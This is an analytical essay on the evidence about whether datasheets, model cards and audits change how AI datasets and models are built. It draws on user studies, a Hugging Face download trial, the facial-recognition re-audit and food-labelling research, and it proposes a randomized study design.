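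More papers propose documentation frameworks than test them. In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed frameworks for documenting data, models or whole systems. Only eight came with evidence about how the framework worked in use. Another 14 papers supplied evidence without proposing a framework. Winecoff and Bogen chose papers for their relevance instead of searching systematically, so they may have missed some.

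### Reading the document

*Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) reports the most direct test of datasheets so far. Boyd recruited 23 people who work with machine learning, eight of them students, and gave them a task from a fictional chain of jewellery shops. The chain wanted to detect faces on its security cameras, and later to recognise repeat thieves and spot suspicious behaviour. Each participant received a description of the task and 171 photographs of faces, and had about 25 minutes to plan an approach while thinking aloud. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also received a datasheet for the photographs.

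Ten of the 11 participants read at least part of the datasheet unprompted. Three exclaimed at its length and moved on, but came back when they had questions about the data. Boyd had worried that nobody would open it, so this was a good result. But the participants had only a few files to look at and knew that a researcher was recording their screens.

At work, people often ask a colleague about a dataset instead of reading its documentation. Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 practitioners at a large technology company for *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*. One practitioner complained that most people glance at the team's wiki page and then set up a meeting to ask questions. Several thought the code that produced a dataset was its best documentation.

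Dataset users may miss even a clear statement in the documentation. Reid and Williams (2023), in *Right the Docs*, interviewed 13 people who work with voice data or similar recordings. One had used a popular speech dataset for some time before listening to it and realising that all the speakers were North American, although the paper describing the dataset stated this explicitly. Reid and Williams also examined the documentation of nine voice datasets. Eight gave some information about the speakers' gender, but only two covered accent and one covered age.

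Liang and colleagues ran a trial on Hugging Face to test whether documentation affects which models people choose. They picked 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one, and a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for them. They uploaded 26 of the cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next. They compared the models' average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after each upload with those of 92 similar models.

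In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison models did not change significantly. In the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2% (−1.5% to 5.9%), almost exactly as much as downloads of the comparison models. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but it fell within three weeks of both uploads.

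Liang and colleagues give no combined estimate, and the result depends heavily on the weighting. Weighting the two batches by number of models gives an average rise of about 12%, but weighting them by precision gives about 3%. The second batch's much wider interval suggests that a few models may account for most of its increase. They also don't say that they chose at random which models got a card.

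If the effect is real, it gives developers a selfish reason to write cards. But the trial measured downloads, which don't show whether anyone read the limitations or chose a more suitable model. Honest warnings in a card might even reduce a model's downloads. The models had also already been trained, so a new card could not change their training data.

### Noticing a problem

Boyd deliberately chose a skewed set of photographs. About 71% showed men, and 89% showed people who appeared to be white. According to the datasheet, the photographs came from a website with mostly white, male users, and the people pictured had not necessarily consented to publication. The task raised other ethical problems, such as treating shoppers as suspects before they had done anything.

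After the planning session, Boyd interviewed the participants, starting with general questions about their plans and ending with a direct question about ethical or legal issues. These were the main results:

| | With a datasheet (11 people) | Without (12 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Raised an ethical issue unprompted | 7 | 4 |
| Raised biased training data unprompted | 5 | 4 |
| First raised an ethical issue in the interview | 3 | 8 |
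| Never raised one | 1 | 0 |
| Suggested collecting more data | 5 | 3 |
| Suggested replacing the dataset | 4 | 0 |

The first row is Boyd's main evidence that datasheets help people notice problems. The rates were 64% with a datasheet and 33% without, but the groups were very small. Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives a p-value of about 0.22. This means if datasheets had no effect, random assignment would still produce a difference at least this large in about 22% of such experiments. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of no datasheet to 59 points in favour of a datasheet. An experiment would need around 40 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of this size.

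The evidence is even weaker for problems with the make-up of the data. Almost as many people spotted the skew without a datasheet as with one, perhaps because they could see it in the photographs. A datasheet might help more with problems that people can't see in the data. The timing may also have reduced the difference. Boyd ran the sessions in July 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, when many engineers were probably already thinking about race and policing.

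How participants came to notice ethical issues is more informative than the totals. Four raised their first ethical issue while reading the datasheet. One started wondering about bias when reading how the creators had sampled the pictures, which supports the idea that plain facts about collection can prompt reflection. The only participant who never mentioned an ethical issue had a datasheet but did not read it.

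All the participants without a datasheet raised an issue once Boyd interviewed them, though five did so only when she asked directly. They therefore knew enough to recognise a problem but had not thought that looking for one was part of the task. Boyd suggests that asking engineers about ethical issues could help a lot. A manager could do that in a minute, though people might start answering "no" out of habit if the question came up at every meeting.

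Boyd's participants read a datasheet that someone else had written, whereas Heger and colleagues asked the 14 practitioners in their study to fill one in. The practitioners received a 15-page form with all the datasheet questions, to answer for a dataset they had worked with recently. They did not connect the questions with possible harms until an interviewer prompted them, in some cases more than once. When asked whether there were tasks the dataset should not be used for, five gave some version of "no". One objected to having to speculate about the dataset's possible effects on people and wanted to list only its approved uses.

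This casts doubt on the hope that writing a datasheet will make creators reflect, but Heger and colleagues state that their study is not an evaluation of datasheets. They gave participants the entire form at once, without adapting it to the participants' work or telling them when to answer each question. Most of the datasets were for use inside the company, so their creators may have seen little need to explain them to outsiders. A few participants found the exercise thought-provoking, and one began thinking about other datasets while filling in the form.

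Software can prompt people more actively to document their models. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2022) introduced DocML, a tool built into the program many data scientists use to write code. It encourages them to write a model card as they develop a model, with particular emphasis on the ethics sections. In a lab study with 16 participants, those using DocML documented their models better and considered ethical concerns more deliberately.

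This supports writing documentation during the work instead of at the end. But Bhat and colleagues measured the documentation and what people considered, not whether the training data changed. The study was also too short to show whether people would keep paying attention to the prompts after several months.

### Deciding what to do about it

In Boyd's experiment, all four people who suggested replacing the dataset had a datasheet. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.04 for this difference, the strongest statistical result in the study. But readers can make several comparisons from her results, and the more they make, the more likely one is to look convincing by chance. Boyd also classified the answers herself, knowing who had a datasheet. The finding is a good reason to run a larger experiment, but not to assume that datasheets improve decisions.

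The participants also disagreed about what better data would look like. Four wanted it to match the shops' customers or location, and four wanted equal numbers from each group. One wanted it to match the population of criminals, which could build biased policing into the system. To correct the skew, two considered darkening photographs of light-skinned people, although one of them had second thoughts because facial features differ too. Noticing that data is skewed therefore doesn't settle what a team should collect.

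People also need a reason to act. One of Heger and colleagues' interviewees explained that "nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork", because the job was to ship products. From the studies they reviewed, Winecoff and Bogen identified four kinds of obstacle:

- People lack the time, money or incentives to document their work.
- Different teams don't communicate well.
- Employees are unaware of ethical problems, or find it hard to act on them.
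- Documentation doesn't fit into people's existing tools and routines.

A better template could help with the last of these, and perhaps with awareness. It would do little for an engineer who has noticed a problem but whose manager wants the product next week. One of Boyd's participants stressed the importance of being able to speak up without losing one's job. She suggests making ethical questions part of engineers' job descriptions and performance reviews, so that those who delay a product for a good reason get credit for it.

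### Changing the data

None of these experiments could have shown a change in collection. Boyd's participants were deciding whether to use photographs someone else had gathered. Heger and colleagues' practitioners described datasets that already existed. Ten of them chose datasets that grow continuously, so answering the questions could have affected what they collected next. But the study ended with a second interview, on average two weeks after the first, and did not track later changes to the data.

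Some creators investigated "unknown" values while writing Google's Data Cards. Anecdotes like this don't show how often such investigations happen, or whether anyone went on to collect different data.

The person who writes the documentation may also have no say in which groups the data includes. One of Reid and Williams' interviewees described making voice datasets to a client's specification, which set percentages for accents and genders. In that arrangement, the client largely decides whom to record before the supplier starts work. To influence that decision, the datasheet's questions would have to reach whoever writes the specification. A supplier that noticed a missing group might need the client's permission, and more money, to add it.

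Developers do revise their data for other reasons. The dataset builders whom Cha and colleagues interviewed described a cycle of improving the data to improve the model. A poor test result for one group may therefore lead to more changes in a dataset than a paragraph about its limitations. If so, the subgroup results in a model card would be more likely to change the data than the card's other sections, but only if the developer considers that group's results worth improving.

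### Publishing other companies' errors

The best evidence that outside pressure can change a product comes from an audit. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini repeated the *Gender Shades* test in August 2018 on the three services it had named. They also tested services from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered. These are the error rates, in per cent:

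| Company | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 1.6 | 34.5 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 4.4 | 34.7 | 17.0 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7 | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6 | Not tested | 22.5 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and each improved most for darker-skinned women. Amazon and Kairos could have read the same study and tested their own products, but in 2018 their error rates for darker-skinned women were still close to those of the named companies a year earlier. This suggests that companies react much more strongly to bad results about themselves than about their industry.

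The comparison has a serious gap because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they might also have improved from an even worse position. With only five companies, other differences between them could also explain the results. And because Raji and Buolamwini reused the same portraits, the named companies could have tuned their services to that kind of picture and improved less on other kinds.

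In June 2018, Microsoft announced that it had expanded its training and test data and started collecting new data focused on skin tone, gender and age. It had also improved the model, so the announcement doesn't show how much of the gain came from the data. This is still one of the clearest cases of a developer collecting more varied data in response to published results, and it happened without a public datasheet.

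Model cards rely on companies to publish the same kind of error rates voluntarily. The re-audit provides some support for disaggregated evaluation but much weaker support for model cards, because Buolamwini and Gebru chose the test, did not need the companies' cooperation, and published results that made the companies look bad. A company that writes its own card can choose an easier test or leave out the subgroup with the worst result.

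Audits like this are also hard to extend to other products. The researchers needed only portraits and access to services anyone could buy. They could not have tested a hiring tool that employers use privately, and checking a chatbot for every group and task would take far more than one benchmark.

### Withdrawing a dataset

Dataset creators can respond to criticism more drastically by taking a dataset offline. In 2019, Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, which contained about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people. Duke University withdrew DukeMTMC, which contained surveillance videos its researchers had filmed on campus, the same year. Critics had objected that the people shown had not consented and that companies were using the data for surveillance.

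*Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship* (2021), by Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan, analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited these two datasets or a third, Labeled Faces in the Wild. It found that researchers continued to use the withdrawn data through copies and new datasets derived from it. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* describes hundreds of papers based on withdrawn data. It adds that researchers ignored warnings about datasets' limits, and that derived datasets sometimes omitted the warnings.

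A datasheet written after a dataset's release, like the one for BookCorpus, has the same weakness, because it doesn't affect a team that downloads a copy without it. Peng and colleagues therefore wanted creators, conferences and later users to share responsibility for a dataset throughout its life. For example, a conference could check whether submitted papers use withdrawn data. Such a check would reach researchers who had never seen the original web page.

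Withdrawing a dataset might also discourage people from collecting data in the same way again. Peng and colleagues did not test this, since they studied what happened to existing datasets. Withdrawal could even increase reliance on other old datasets if nobody pays for a replacement.

### What food labels changed

Food labelling provides indirect evidence about mandatory disclosure, because food companies have had to disclose what is in their products for decades. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Siyi Shangguan and colleagues combined 60 studies of food labelling. Most measured what customers ate, but a few measured whether companies changed their recipes, which is more like developers changing their data.

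Shangguan and colleagues found that labelling reduced artificial trans fat in products by 64.3% (95% confidence interval 37.5% to 91.1%) and sodium by 8.9% (0.6% to 17.3%). These estimates are based on only three results for trans fat and four for sodium. They found no significant change in calories, saturated fat or fibre. Disclosure can therefore change what companies make, but its effect varies greatly by ingredient.

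Trans fat was an unusually good candidate for change through labeling because it was widely known to be harmful, a label could report it as one number, and companies could replace it with other fats. American companies had to list it from 1 January 2006, and *How Much Can Product Reformulation Improve Diet Quality in Households with Children* describes substantial changes to recipes as a result. Companies also faced other pressure, such as New York City's decision in December 2006 to restrict trans fat in restaurants.

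Whether a label leads companies to change their recipes also depends on its form. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, a systematic review, covers 26 articles about recipe changes. The two studies of labels that only list amounts found no effect. Almost all the articles about labels that interpret the amounts, for example with traffic-light colours, found some change. The trans-fat label only listed an amount, but shoppers who had heard that trans fat was bad didn't need help interpreting it.

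A figure about training data usually needs interpretation. If the card for a speech dataset intended for a helpline shows that 3% of speakers are over 65, most buyers won't know whether that is a problem unless the card also shows that 30% of the helpline's callers are over 65. A documentation rule that requires a comparison with the intended users would therefore probably put more pressure on developers than one that requires only a description.

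Even an interpretive label can fail to change what companies sell. New York City required chain restaurants to put a warning icon beside high-sodium dishes. *Changes in consumer purchasing patterns at New York City chain restaurants* cites an evaluation of menus about a year later, which found no reduction in the number of these dishes. A year may have been too short, since restaurants would have had to change recipes that customers liked.

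Disclosure can also backfire. After the United States made companies label sesame as an allergen, some began adding sesame to foods that had not contained it, because adding a little and declaring it was easier than keeping every trace out of a factory. Shen and colleagues use this example to warn that AI developers may relabel or reprocess their data instead of improving it. A developer could write that its data "may underrepresent older people" and consider the problem dealt with.

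Shen and colleagues describe three conditions for disclosure to change what companies do. Readers must be able to understand it, they must have a better product to switch to, and their choices must push companies toward what the law was meant to achieve. They use the term "impact gap" for what is missing when disclosure fails to do this. (This comes on top of the enforcement gap, since a false or missing disclosure is even less likely to help.)

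Ordinary chatbot users meet few of these conditions. They are unlikely to read about training data, and most large models learn from similar web pages, so switching to another chatbot may not help. Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profit groups who can explain them to everyone else. A large buyer, such as the city in the helpline example, is in a stronger position because it can compare several suppliers before it pays.

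### A study that would settle it

A convincing experiment would need teams that have not yet collected their data. Suppose a funding body gives 110 small projects $10,000 each to record speech for a stated purpose, such as a benefits helpline. It randomly assigns half the teams to answer the datasheet's questions about composition and collection before they recruit anyone, and to update the answers afterwards. The other teams hear about the datasheet, and complete it, only after they finish. Readers would then have the same kind of information about both groups.

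The main outcome should be how closely the speakers match the people who will use the system. Before the random draw, independent experts would set a target for each project, such as the ages and dialects of a helpline's callers. If teams were judged against their own targets, a team that had never considered older callers could appear to have met its goal. The experts would not tell the teams the target, because a datasheet is partly supposed to make teams name one themselves.

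The researchers would also have to ask every speaker the same questions about age, sex and dialect, rather than rely on the teams' own records. Teams that saw the datasheet early would probably record more traits, which could make their speakers seem more varied than the other teams' speakers even if they were not.

With these answers, they could calculate Hadfield and Konya's index, on which 1 is a perfect match. For a helpline where 30% of callers but only 3% of speakers are over 65, the index for age is 0.73. If 11% of speakers were over 65, it would be 0.81. If scores vary between teams with a standard deviation of 0.15, an experiment with 55 teams in each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of this size.

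The true effect might well be smaller, since some teams will lose interest at each step between reading a question and changing a plan. If one team in five improved its sample from 0.73 to a perfect match and the others changed nothing, the average gain would be about 0.05, and the experiment would need around 120 teams in each group. A finding of "no significant difference" in a study as small as Boyd's would therefore be very weak evidence that documentation has no effect.

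Better representation is useful only if it improves the system, so the researchers should also train the same kind of model on each dataset and test each model on the same set of callers. They should report each group's error rate and how much the teams spent, since a better mix may mean fewer recordings, as in the helpline example.

A second random draw could test incentives. The funder would promise half of the teams in each group a bonus if their speakers closely matched the system's intended users. If the datasheet helped only teams with a bonus, that would suggest its questions work only when someone rewards good answers. If teams with a bonus did equally well with or without the datasheet, a buyer could save everyone time by putting the bonus in the contract instead of requiring a datasheet.

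Recording speech for 110 projects would cost $1.1 million, somewhat more than Sony spent on FHIBE, excluding salaries. But a funder that already pays for such projects would pay extra only for measuring the results. The findings would apply best to small teams that recruit people directly. They would apply less well to a company that gathers billions of web pages, where a few engineers decide what to keep and there may be only one dataset to study.

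Researchers could study larger changes without running an experiment. Bablani, Ni Mhurchu and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of voluntary front-of-pack nutrition labelling on packaged food reformulation*, used difference-in-differences. They compared how recipes changed over several years in Auckland and Sydney supermarkets for products whose makers adopted a health-star label and for products without one. The same method could compare datasets at NeurIPS, which began requiring a responsible-AI file in 2026, with datasets at conferences that have no such rule.

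The first year would be too early to judge, since many teams had probably finished collecting their data by then. Authors could also avoid the requirement by submitting elsewhere, which would make the remaining NeurIPS datasets look better even if nobody had changed how they collected data. The researchers would also have to examine the recordings and images themselves, because if they relied on the documentation, a team that had only learned to describe its data more fully would seem to have collected better data.
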